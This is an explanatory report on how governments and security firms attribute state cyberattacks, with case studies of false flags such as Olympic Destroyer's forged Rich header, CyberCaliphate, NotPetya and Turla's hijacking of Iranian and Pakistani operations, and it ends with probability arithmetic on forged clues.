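In the United States, the White House can name a culprit in a political statement, the Justice Department in criminal charges, the Treasury in sanctions, and the FBI and CISA in technical advisories. None of them needs a foreign government's consent. This helps explain how American agencies could blame hackers tied to China for Salt Typhoon within about a month and leave it to the Treasury to name a company. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared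 164 official attributions by four countries: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses who was responsible, and ministers decide whether to name them publicly. Britain often attributes intrusions jointly with the other members of the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Egloff and Smeets, these countries have streamlined their joint attributions and so need less time to prepare them.

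The European Union is slower because each member state decides for itself whom to blame, and a declaration on behalf of the whole EU needs all 27 to agree. One reluctant government can delay or weaken the text, and the need for wording that everyone accepts may explain why the EU's declaration on the Exchange case was so vague. Sanctions also need unanimity. The EU did not sanction the four GRU officers caught in The Hague until July 2020, more than two years later, partly because it had no sanctions regime for cyberattacks before May 2019.

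Joint statements take time, but they can make an accusation more believable. The Dutch spent part of their six months of silence working with Britain and the United States to lobby other governments. Within a day of the announcement, 17 more states, the EU and NATO had backed it in some form. Egloff argues that such coalitions help when an accuser keeps its evidence secret, because the public may trust several governments more than a single one.

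How much more trust an attribution deserves when several governments support it depends on what each government checked. Rupp and Paulus found that states sometimes support another country's attribution without making their own assessment. If twenty governments have all read the same American or British intelligence, their agreement reflects only one investigation. Their support shows that they are willing to annoy the accused state, but it is not evidence of who did it.

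### Palo Alto Networks and the missing country

Companies can name a culprit without allies' consent, but they have customers and staff to consider. In early February 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a spying campaign in which hackers had broken into government and critical infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. It attributed the campaign to a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia".

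However, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft of Unit 42's report had connected the hackers to Beijing and that the researchers were confident of the link (Insurance Journal, 2026). They said executives had ordered the draft changed because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. Reuters had reported in January that China had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto.

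The company first replied, in part, that "Attribution is irrelevant." Its vice president of global communications, Nicole Hockin, then said that the missing attribution had nothing to do with "procurement regulations in China" and called any other suggestion "speculative and false". She said the wording reflected how best to inform and protect governments. In the replies Reuters reported, the company disputed the motive but did not say whether an earlier draft named China.

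Both sources were anonymous, and neither gave Reuters the draft's exact words, but other facts make their account plausible. Palo Alto had blamed China for hacking as recently as September 2025, so it had no general policy against naming the country. The published report also contained strong hints of Chinese involvement. The hackers worked in a time zone that includes China, and they turned to Czech government systems after the Czech president had met the Dalai Lama. Tom Hegel of the rival company SentinelOne judged the campaign to be part of a broader pattern of spying linked to China.

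Palo Alto listed five offices in China on its website, and more than 70 people there named it as their employer on LinkedIn. Thomas Rid, who had studied how investigators attribute intrusions, told Reuters that companies had always taken risks by naming culprits, and that those with local staff had to ask whether doing so would endanger their employees. A smaller firm with no business in China would face less of this pressure.

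The executives may have hoped to avoid trouble with Beijing, but on 6 August 2026 China's internet regulator opened a review of Palo Alto's products, according to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). The regulator cited national security and did not mention the spying report. *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks* (Hess, 2026) places the review amid wider tensions between China and the United States over technology supply chains and AI.

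When a company's report names no country, Unit 42's letter and number grades for evidence don't help a reader tell whether the analysts lacked evidence or the executives were afraid to name one.

### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

Governments also say less when nobody has the job of producing a full account. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the US Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private experts examined major incidents. The most important of its three completed reviews concerned a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from senior American officials' accounts on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

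The Trump administration dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in January 2025, while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo that justified ending memberships of several advisory committees as "eliminating the misuse of resources". *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign* (Livesay, 2025) reports that Jamil Jaffer, a former member, argued in April that no government body was adequately examining Salt Typhoon. In May, four Democratic senators complained that the public would not get a fuller account of the campaign's origin and scale, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*.

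Losing the board did not stop the attribution, because the FBI and CISA had already blamed hackers tied to China, and the board's main task was to explain how intrusions had happened and what to change. But a finished review might have revealed when American agencies first noticed Salt Typhoon, the missing date needed to measure how long attribution took.

Reviews can also get in the way of an investigation. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, recalls that during the response to Salt Typhoon, companies feared CISA would share what they told it with the board. Greene, who helped create the board and sat on it, wants it revived, but he recommends separating it from CISA and waiting until an incident is over to start a review.

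No successor has taken over the Salt Typhoon inquiry. When Greene wrote in September 2025, the administration had kept the order that created the board but appointed no new members. A year later, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November 2026, a bipartisan group proposed a board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither bill has become law. The Senate's main response to Salt Typhoon itself is a proposal for voluntary security standards for telephone companies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

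CISA has also lost about 1,000 workers (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). Having fewer staff could slow investigations, but American agencies' recent attributions do not show how much the departures have mattered.

### The case for silence

Some scholars think a victim can do better by saying nothing. Edwards et al. (2017) modelled the choice as a game, partly to work out when a victim should tolerate an attack. In their model, the victim's best move depends on how vulnerable the attacker is, how much the victim knows, what each outcome is worth and what each side believes about the other. A victim that is unsure of the culprit, or has no workable punishment, has less to gain from blaming anyone.

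Egloff and Smeets list further drawbacks of public accusations. An accusation may deepen hostility between two countries, and it can flatter a state that wants to be seen breaking the rules. It may also encourage other states to try similar operations. Some observers believe that Iran expanded its online influence operations after seeing how much attention Russia's had received. A private warning avoids most of these problems, and the accuser can still threaten to go public later.

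Staying silent also has drawbacks. If a government tolerates an activity for years, others may conclude that it accepts it. Other potential victims also stay exposed. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in 2020 that network administrators fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Governments can get part of that benefit by publishing the technical details without naming a culprit, but only part, because by Neuberger's account the name itself prompts people to act.

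Governments sometimes have sensible reasons not to name a culprit they have identified, so the number of public attributions is a poor measure of how good investigators are. Suppose a country suffers 100 state intrusions. The government would publicly attribute 20 of them if its investigators solved 80 and it named the culprit in a quarter of those, or if they solved only 25 and it named the culprit in four-fifths. Officials who have failed to solve a case also have good reason to let people think they are holding something back, so silence is not a sign that they know the culprit.

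The date of a correct attribution is more informative because it sets an upper limit on how long the identification took, though the actual time can be much shorter. In The Hague the limit was 174 days, although the Dutch had caught the men within three days of their landing.

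## How did Olympic Destroyer mislead investigators, and how was it solved?

Malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, two months before Dutch officers caught the GRU's hackers near the OPCW. Its makers had copied pieces of other groups' malware into it so that investigators would blame North Korea or China. The United States and Britain formally blamed the GRU 983 days after the attack, more than four times the longest lag among the 12 attributed cases measured earlier. The false clues confused security companies for a few weeks but probably explain little of the remaining delay.

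### The attack on the opening ceremony

Sang-jin Oh, who ran the Games' computer systems, was in the stadium on the evening of 9 February 2018. Seconds before the ceremony began, he read on his phone that the password servers (domain controllers) were going down one after another. The stadium's Wi-Fi failed, televisions around the venues stopped working, and some ticket holders could not get in. Oh's staff rebuilt servers, but the malware erased them again, and around midnight they took the whole network offline. They had it running again just before 8 a.m., 12 hours after the attack. The journalist Andy Greenberg described the night on the podcast Darknet Diaries.

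Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, named the malware Olympic Destroyer. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole the passwords stored on a computer, added them to a new copy of itself, and used them to log in to other computers. It erased files on shared drives, deleted backups and left Windows unable to restart. At a ski resort, it stopped the lifts and gates. According to Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, the attackers deliberately released it there from the server that controlled the lifts and gates.

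### Clues to three countries

The organisers confirmed an attack on 11 February but did not say whom they suspected. People had already uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a website where researchers can download suspicious files, so companies could immediately compare the malware with known tools. Most of the claims in the table come from Mercer and Rascagneres's *Olympic Destroyer* (2018), Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), and SecurityWeek's news round-up, *Researchers Warn Against Knee-Jerk Attribution of ‘Olympic Destroyer’ Attack*. CrowdStrike's statements and Microsoft's withdrawal come from Securelist.

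| Company | When | What it reported | How firmly it named a culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | 12 Feb (day 3) | Techniques also seen in NotPetya and BadRabbit, two attacks widely blamed on Russia | Named nobody |
| Intezer | 12 Feb (day 3) | Code fragments "uniquely linked" to Chinese hacking groups | Strong hint at China |
| Microsoft | By 14 Feb (day 5) | An exploit that BadRabbit had used | Named nobody, and withdrew the finding days later |
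| Recorded Future | 14 Feb (day 5) | Slight similarities to the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean group | Named nobody, and suggested a false flag |
| CrowdStrike | Mid-February | Password theft in international sport in late 2017 by Fancy Bear, a Russian group | Said no evidence tied the group to this attack |

Most of these clues were weaker than they looked. Intezer found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by the Chinese group APT3. But *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* (Rascagneres and Lee, 2018) pointed out that APT3's tool was itself based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for making encryption keys, which it had seen only in the tools of APT10, another Chinese group. The paper had no such explanation for that function.

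The malware also loaded some data structures from a published exploit but never used them. They could have been a trap or left over from an abandoned feature, and they may have caused Microsoft's mistake.

The resemblance to Lazarus was more specific. Before erasing anything, Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, a name much like the filenames Lazarus hackers had used when robbing a bank in Bangladesh. It overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as their malware had. But the defence company BAE Systems had published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

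### The fingerprint that did not fit

On 13 February, four days after the attack, Kaspersky found what looked like much better evidence against North Korea. It was in the Rich header, a record near the start of most program files built with Microsoft's Visual Studio.

Programmers usually write a program in several pieces, which a tool called the linker joins into one file. Microsoft's linker also records which tools made the pieces, in a part of the file known as the Rich header. Each entry lists a tool, its build number and the number of items it produced. A program with three C++ source files, for instance, has an entry for the C++ compiler with the number 3. The linker scrambles the entries with a simple cipher and puts the key at the end, next to the word "Rich", so anyone who knows the format can read them. Microsoft has never documented the header, and many programmers do not know it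 is there. Two programs from the same team may have identical headers, so the header can help investigators identify who made a program.

The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component was identical to one in malware from BlueNoroff, the part of Lazarus that robs banks. It matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection, harmless or malicious. A match this rare would have an enormous likelihood ratio only if nobody would copy the header, and an attacker who knew about it could do that by pasting a short string of bytes from one file into another.

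Kaspersky's accounts differ on how much the match fooled its researchers. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), a Kaspersky press release, says they preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* says the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning", and that they held back for that reason.

Investigators had reason to doubt that North Korea's Lazarus group was responsible. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the program. Olympic Destroyer used the password "123" and stored it in the program, so it gave no real protection. North Korea also had little reason to disrupt a ceremony at which its athletes marched with South Korea's and its leader's sister was a guest.

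Igor Sumenkov, a researcher at Kaspersky, then compared the header with the program it sat in. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, which dates from 1998. The program referred to a Windows component that did not exist at that time, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A genuine header would have listed the 2010 tools. Kaspersky's researchers built an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header. They concluded that someone had copied the header from BlueNoroff's malware.

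Another version of the component, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, supported this conclusion because its header matched its contents. According to its timestamp, it was compiled at 10:42 GMT, after the attack on the ski resort hotels had begun and 18 minutes before the opening ceremony. The attackers had also removed a one-hour delay before the computer shut down. Kaspersky inferred that they were in a hurry and forgot to paste in the false header. Timestamps are easy to change, so it is less certain that the attackers were in a hurry than that they forged the header.

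Kaspersky presented its findings on 8 March, 27 days after the attack, according to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018). Kaspersky is a Russian company, but readers did not have to trust it, because anyone with the two files could repeat the comparison.

Discovering the forgery made Lazarus an unlikely culprit but did not reveal the forger. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have framed itself. That would have been a strange risk to take, because Lazarus could not know that anyone would detect the forgery, and it would be blamed if nobody did.

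### How the trail reached Russia

Anonymous officials named Russia well before Kaspersky published its proof. On 25 February, 16 days after the attack, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed the GRU. SecurityWeek's *Russia Hacked Olympics Computers, Turned Blame on North Korea* reports that, according to these officials, the GRU had controlled 300 Olympic computers in early February and had used a North Korean internet provider as a disguise. But the officials could not say whether the GRU had activated the malware, so they had linked it more firmly to the break-in than to the sabotage.

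Outsiders could not check the claim. Schneier (2018) noted in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* that the evidence was classified. He doubted that Russia was taking revenge for its doping ban, but said he did not know. The day after the newspaper report, Rascagneres and Lee still judged the public evidence too contradictory to name anyone, though they acknowledged that intelligence agencies might have more evidence.

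According to Greenberg, Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, made more progress by setting aside the worm and studying the infected Word documents that the hackers had emailed to Olympic organisations from November 2017. The hackers had disguised the malicious commands with a particular tool, and Matonis found a few other documents with the same features. Some of them targeted Ukrainian companies, government agencies and LGBT activists. Russia was much more likely than North Korea or China to target these groups.

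Matonis then looked up the domains that the documents contacted, the internet addresses those domains had used, and other domains connected to the same addresses. After a few steps he found account-loginserve.com, which he recognised from an FBI alert about the hackers who had broken into American state election boards in 2016. In July 2018, American prosecutors attributed those intrusions to the GRU's Unit 74455, which linked Olympic Destroyer to that unit.

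A shared domain is weak evidence on its own, so the podcast host's description of it as a "smoking gun" is too strong. The link is convincing mainly because it fits the choice of Ukrainian targets. It would also have been harder to forge than a header, because someone framing Unit 74455 would have had to send phishing emails to the right Ukrainians and arrange the right servers months before the Games.

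Kaspersky also traced the traffic from a hotel in Pyeongchang to a server in Argentina, which someone using the privacy service NordVPN had bought from a Bulgarian reseller. Fancy Bear, which Kaspersky calls Sofacy, had used similar services. In mid-2018, Securelist's *Hades, the actor behind Olympic Destroyer is still alive* rated the connection to Sofacy at only "low to moderate confidence". Fancy Bear and Unit 74455 are both part of the GRU, but researchers track them separately, so this clue probably pointed to the wrong team within the right agency.

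### The charges of October 2020

A grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455, the group known as Sandworm, on 15 October 2020, and the Justice Department announced the charges four days later. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin wrote parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya, and that the unit deliberately imitated Lazarus's malware. It also alleges that Anatoliy Kovalev wrote and sent an email on 28 December 2017 that appeared to come from South Korea's counter-terrorism centre. The indictment does not reveal how investigators knew who had written what. Greenberg suspects that Western intelligence agencies had hacked the unit.

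Britain blamed the same unit on the day of the announcement. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible and accuses it of posing as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia has repeatedly denied the allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

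In mid-2018 Kaspersky saw what it believed were the same hackers attacking financial organisations in Russia, and wondered whether this was another false flag. The indictment may explain these attacks. Prosecutors allege that Kovalev also sent phishing emails to Russian companies, apparently to make money for himself.

The motive is less clear than the prosecutors suggest. They describe the campaign as a response to the International Olympic Committee's decision on 5 December 2017 to stop Russians from competing under their own flag, but they also say the preparations began in early November. Kaspersky found that the hackers had bought the server in Argentina even earlier, on 10 October. The GRU may have expected the ban, since investigations into Russian doping had been going on for years.

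### What the deception bought

The false clues produced contradictory headlines, but none of the companies in the table formally accused North Korea or China. Kaspersky publicly discredited the best clue against North Korea within four weeks. Rascagneres and Lee worried that a guilty state could cite companies' mistaken guesses when denying responsibility. Even weak hints can be useful for such a denial.

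There is no public evidence that the deception fooled American intelligence for long. By day 16, officials were blaming the GRU and saying it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. They may have suspected North Korea before then, but nothing published shows what they thought in the first two weeks.

Another 967 days passed before the formal accusation. Investigators may have spent some of that time ruling out the false suspects, especially as the officials had not yet tied the GRU to the sabotage itself. But building a criminal case against named officers also takes time. Scott Brady, the federal prosecutor in Pittsburgh, said his team had worked for more than two years to expose them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The indictment also covers attacks on Georgia in October 2019, so prosecutors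 could not have brought it in that form until 20 months after the Olympics.

Britain's statement lists when it blamed the GRU for other attacks by the same unit:

| Attack | Britain blamed the GRU | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut in Ukraine, December 2015 | February 2020 | 50 months |
| Power cut in Ukraine, December 2016 | February 2020 | 38 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
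| BadRabbit, October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 months |
| Georgian websites, October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months |

Britain took longer to attribute each of the two power cuts than the Olympic attack, although neither power cut is known to have involved a comparable deception. A wait of 32 months can therefore happen without an elaborate false flag.

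Britain also passed up two earlier chances to name the culprit, in October 2018 and February 2020, when it blamed the GRU for several other attacks but not for the one on the Olympics. It may still have lacked enough evidence, or it may have been waiting for the American charges. When Britain finally attributed the Olympics attack, it also revealed that the GRU had been scouting the organisers of the Tokyo Games, which gave it a new reason to speak.

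## What other deceptions have states used, and did they work?

The makers of Olympic Destroyer copied another group's code. Other state hackers have posed as activists, criminals or foreigners, and one Russian group has worked from inside other countries' spying operations. Before the attack on the Winter Olympics, the Kaspersky researchers Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) collected examples in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*. They argued that attribution depends heavily on luck, attackers' mistakes and traces that anyone can copy, and that skilled hackers already knew which traces investigators looked for.

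### CyberCaliphate: a false group of activists

On 8 April 2015 hackers knocked the French television network TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist propaganda on its website and social media accounts. They called themselves CyberCaliphate and claimed to support Islamic State. All 12 channels were down for 18 hours, according to The Independent's *TV5Monde hack*, and the French government spoke of a "terrorist attack". The hackers had first entered the network on 23 January. The network's director-general later told the BBC that they had come within hours of destroying the station, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS*.

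Between December 2014 and the TV5Monde attack, hackers using the name CyberCaliphate took over a New Mexico newspaper's app and the Twitter accounts of *Newsweek* and US Central Command. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade treat all these takeovers as the work of one Russian front. But press reports at the time linked the Central Command takeover to Junaid Hussain, a British member of Islamic State, so the TV5Monde hackers may have borrowed a name that real jihadists were using.

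Researchers uncovered the deception through the hackers' servers and domains. FireEye found that the website publishing TV5Monde's stolen data was in the same block of internet addresses as servers used by Fancy Bear, a GRU hacking group. Other researchers linked the registration details of CyberCaliphate's domain to Fancy Bear's domains. By 10 June, nine weeks after the attack, French investigators suspected hackers based in Russia, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *France TV cyberattack probe focusing on Russian hackers* (2015).

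Britain blamed the GRU for the sabotage in October 2018. France waited until April 2025, ten years after the attack, when the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* named Fancy Bear as the group responsible. The disguise can explain only the first two months of that delay. The Kyiv Independent's *France accuses Russia of escalating cyberattacks since 2021* reports that France had never before accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence, which suggests that political caution caused much of the delay.

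It is unclear why Russia would pose as Islamic State in France. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, suggests that false flags in cyberspace may be meant to influence public opinion and the political will to respond. If so, two months of confusion may have been enough to do that.

Fake activist groups are easy to invent, but they usually have no history. The North Korean group Lazarus used new names for attack after attack, including "Guardians of Peace" at Sony Pictures and "IsOne" at a South Korean newspaper. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade found that these names fooled few people for long, because each supposed group appeared with its attack and then vanished.

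### NotPetya: sabotage disguised as crime

NotPetya's makers disguised their motive. On 27 June 2017 the malware locked computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim, so news outlets and many security companies first described it as ransomware. If it had been ransomware, a criminal gang would have been a more likely culprit than a government.

The ransom scheme could not have worked. In real ransomware, each victim gets a code that the criminals use to work out the key to that victim's files. Kaspersky's researchers reported the next day that NotPetya's codes were random, so the hackers could not have unlocked the files of anyone who paid. The ransom note also gave every victim the same contact email address, which the provider soon shut down.

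The way NotPetya spread was another clue. The hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine use to file their taxes. This was a better way to damage Ukraine's economy than to collect ransoms. Specialists saw through the disguise in about a day, so the disguise probably explains little of the nearly eight months that Britain and the United States took to blame Russia.

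### WhisperGate and other planted identities

On the night of 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers defaced about 70 Ukrainian government websites. In a message written in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish, they told Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect the worst". The message mentioned Volhynia, where Ukrainian nationalists massacred Poles during the Second World War, and location data in the image that came with it pointed to Warsaw. In the same operation the hackers released WhisperGate, malware that destroyed data and, like NotPetya, displayed a fake ransom demand.

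Polish speakers quickly noticed that the Polish was clumsy and read like a machine translation. The location data proved little, since anyone can type coordinates into an image file. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia within days, and no government is known to have believed that the hackers were Polish. In May, Britain said that Russian military intelligence was almost certainly responsible. Microsoft attributes WhisperGate to a group it calls Cadet Blizzard and considers it less careful about hiding its work than Sandworm or Fancy Bear.

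More skilled hackers have also planted names and languages. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe a new version of Duqu, discovered in 2015, that contained the text "ugly.gorilla". An investigator who searched for it online would have found Wang Dong, the Chinese officer charged in the APT1 case. But parts of the program closely resembled the original Duqu, and Wang's unit is very unlikely to have had the original's source code.

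The makers of another spying program, Cloud Atlas, planted contradictory clues. The version for BlackBerry phones contained Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen", and the Android version contained Hindi. When the operators apparently recognised researchers' computers, they sent those computers an unrelated program of a kind usually associated with China. Clues like these point to nobody in particular, but investigators have to spend time on each of them.

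### Turla: hijacking another state's operation

Turla is a Russian spying group that CISA attributes to Centre 16 of the FSB, the unit that Britain and the European Union blamed for the attack on Poland's grid. In November 2012, Turla noticed that a victim in Europe had called in investigators, who had left the infected computer running. Turla installed Quarian, a rare Chinese program that contacted servers in Beijing, and then removed its own malware. According to Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, the investigators spent many hours on Quarian and assumed that a Chinese group had attacked the victim.

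Turla did not control the servers in Beijing, so Quarian was only a decoy. The group later used other countries' real spying operations as a better disguise.

In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advisories about Neuron and Nautilus, two spying tools that Turla was using. In October 2019, the NCSC and the NSA announced that the tools were very likely Iranian. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) adds that the tools' Iranian owners almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

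Turla had planted its own malware on computers that the Iranian hackers worked from. It copied their lists of victims, their passwords, recordings of what they typed and the code needed to build Neuron. It then used this material in several ways:

- It installed the Iranian tools on new victims' computers, after testing them on victims it had already compromised.
- It connected to backdoors that the Iranian hackers had installed.
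- It sent its own malware to victims through the Iranians' command servers.

An investigator at one of these victims might find a real Iranian tool that Iranian hackers had installed. Kaspersky exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer by showing that the header did not match the program, but a check like that would find no mismatch here because nothing had been forged.

The two agencies separated the groups by comparing many victims. On some computers, the tool had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers and later accessed from an address associated with Turla. Other victims already had Turla's own malware, Snake, and only Turla had connected to the Iranian tool. The tool accepted only commands encrypted with the right keys, so Turla must have had them.

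Iran could have given Turla its hacking tools willingly, but a log recovered from one victim made that unlikely. The log showed that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor and marked the promising ones "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". If Iran had been a partner, Turla could have asked it where the backdoors were instead of searching for them.

The investigation took two years, according to Computer Weekly, and until then the attacks had appeared to come from Iran. The first British advisory may also have caused the opposite mistake in the 23 months before the correction. An investigator who found Neuron and trusted the advisory might have blamed Turla for an intrusion that Iranian hackers had carried out.

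**The Pakistani operation.** In late 2022 Turla began breaking into servers run by a Pakistan-based group that spies on Afghanistan and India. Lumen, the network company that also tracked QTFY, counted 33 such servers. In April 2023 Turla moved on to the Pakistani operators' own computers. Lumen suspects hackers are easy victims because they routinely delete their logs and avoid security software, which can send copies of their secret tools to its maker.

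In Afghanistan, Turla used the Pakistani group's backdoors to install its own malware at the foreign ministry, the intelligence service and consulates. It often gave this malware almost the same file name as the Pakistani group's and started it with the same Windows program. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) describes this as a possible attempt to pass as the Pakistani group.

In India, Turla mostly collected files that the Pakistani hackers had already stolen from military and defence institutions and stored on their own servers, so it did not need to enter those institutions' networks. Investigators there, however thorough, could have found traces only of the Pakistani group.

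The hijacking came to light through traffic outside the victims' networks. Adamitis (2025) recalls in *Sheep Dipped* that the investigation began as a routine one into an intrusion at a power company. Analysts at Lumen, which operates part of the internet's backbone, saw 11 of the Pakistani group's servers communicating with three servers rented from a provider the group had not used before. Microsoft confirmed that the three belonged to Turla. On 4 May 2023, an address in Pakistan was connected simultaneously to one of the group's servers and one of Turla's for almost two hours, which suggested that Turla had access to the computer of one of the group's operators.

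The two companies published their findings in December 2024, two years after the first break-ins. They have not said when they realised that Turla was involved, or whether any victim had blamed Pakistan alone in the meantime.

Microsoft estimates that Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. It believes the purpose was espionage, so misleading investigators may have been a side benefit. The method also limits Turla to victims that another group chose, and if that group is careless, it can trigger an alert that exposes them both.

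### Hiding without framing anyone

Hackers who only want to stay anonymous do not need to frame someone else convincingly. Microsoft reported in the second part of its study that in March and April 2024 Turla reached selected Ukrainian military devices through Amadey, malware that criminals use. Anyone who found Amadey on a soldier's computer would have had good reason to suspect ordinary crime.

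Relay networks now hide where intruders connect from on a large scale. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory issued with agencies from nine other countries, says most China-linked groups probably use them. Like QTRouter, these networks usually make an intruder appear to connect from near the target.

Such a network also makes it harder to link intrusions to one another. Several groups may share one network, and one group may use several, so two intrusions from the same address may have different culprits. Addresses also leave the network as owners update or replace their devices, so published lists of suspicious addresses quickly go out of date.

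Relay networks can run for years. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, compares three that the US government has disrupted:

| Network | Active since | Disrupted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV, used by Volt Typhoon | February 2022 or earlier | December 2023 | At least 22 months |
| Raptor Train, used by a group called Flax Typhoon | May 2020 | September 2024 | 52 months |
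| QTRouter, run by QTFY | Not known (QTFY active since at least 2018) | August 2026 | Not known |

Disruption does not stop the practice. Uren notes that a sister network of KV has more than doubled in size since 2023.

Lumen found that QTFY also disguised its customers' traffic by paying for premium subscriptions to Fastlink, a commercial service that helps people in China get around internet censorship. The traffic left through the same machines as that of thousands of people streaming videos.

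But somebody has to manage a relay network, and that person can leave traces. Lumen saw logins to QTRouter's control panel from addresses in Nanjing, although it cautions that an address alone does not establish where an operator was. Investigators who can see into a shared network may also learn about several of its users at once. And if only Chinese groups use a network, an intrusion that comes through it still points to China, even if nobody can tell which group was responsible.

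### What gave the deceptions away

| Deception | Who was misled | For how long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turla's Chinese decoy, 2012 | The victim's investigators | Not published | Not published |
| CyberCaliphate, 2015 | The French government, at first | About two months | Servers and domain records |
| NotPetya, 2017 | News media and many companies | About a day | A ransom scheme that could not work |
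| Turla in the Iranian operation, exposed 2019 | People investigating the attacks | Perhaps two years | Comparison of many victims, and a recovered log |
| WhisperGate, 2022 | No government, as far as is known | – | Poor Polish and an obvious Russian motive |
| Turla in the Pakistani operation, exposed 2024 | Not known | At most two years | Traffic between servers |

Most of these disguises covered only part of an operation. CyberCaliphate had suitable propaganda but used servers close to Fancy Bear's. NotPetya had a ransom note but spread through Ukrainian tax software. A convincing deception has to be consistent across the code, servers, timing and choice of targets, each of which is harder to fake than a line of text. Hackers who want to fake their choice of targets, for instance, have to break into organisations that do not interest them.

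Turla avoided most of that work by hijacking servers from Iranian and Pakistani hackers, whose operations were already consistent. It still had to connect to those servers and retrieve the stolen files, and those connections revealed its involvement to people who could see them.

Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade therefore think that signals intelligence agencies are best placed to attribute attacks. These agencies may be able to search recorded traffic or watch traffic on routers inside the suspect's country. To fool them, a state would have to disguise its officers' connections and conversations as well as its malware. But the agencies can be slow, as in the Iranian case, which took two years.

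### What a clue is worth if somebody might have planted it

Investigators can allow for forgery when they calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose a clue appears in 50% of group A's operations and, by coincidence, in 1% of everyone else's. Its ratio is 50 ÷ 1, or 50. If 5% of the other attackers would also plant the clue to frame group A, it appears in about 6% of their operations, and the ratio falls to 50 ÷ 6, or about 8. The table starts from a 20% chance that group A was responsible.

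| Other attackers who would plant the clue | Likelihood ratio | Probability that group A was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 93% |
| 1% | 25 | 86% |
| 5% | 8.3 | 68% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 37% |

A rarer clue hardly helps if others can forge it. Even if nobody else ever left this one by coincidence, 5% would still plant it, so the ratio would still be 10 and the probability 71%. A more common clue that nobody could fake might be stronger evidence. If it appeared in 50% of group A's operations and 4% of everyone else's, the ratio would be 12.5 and the probability 76%.

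A second clue of the same kind can even weaken the case. Suppose group A leaves each of two such clues in half of its operations, independently, while forgers always plant both. Investigators would find both clues in 25% of group A's operations and in about 5% of everyone else's. Both clues together are therefore about five times as common in group A's operations, and the probability that group A is responsible falls from 68% with one clue to 56% with two. Real hackers are careless only some of the time, so a complete set of clues should make investigators suspicious.

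The share of attackers who would plant false clues is the hardest number to estimate, because investigators can count only the forgeries they detect.

### The deceptions that nobody has found

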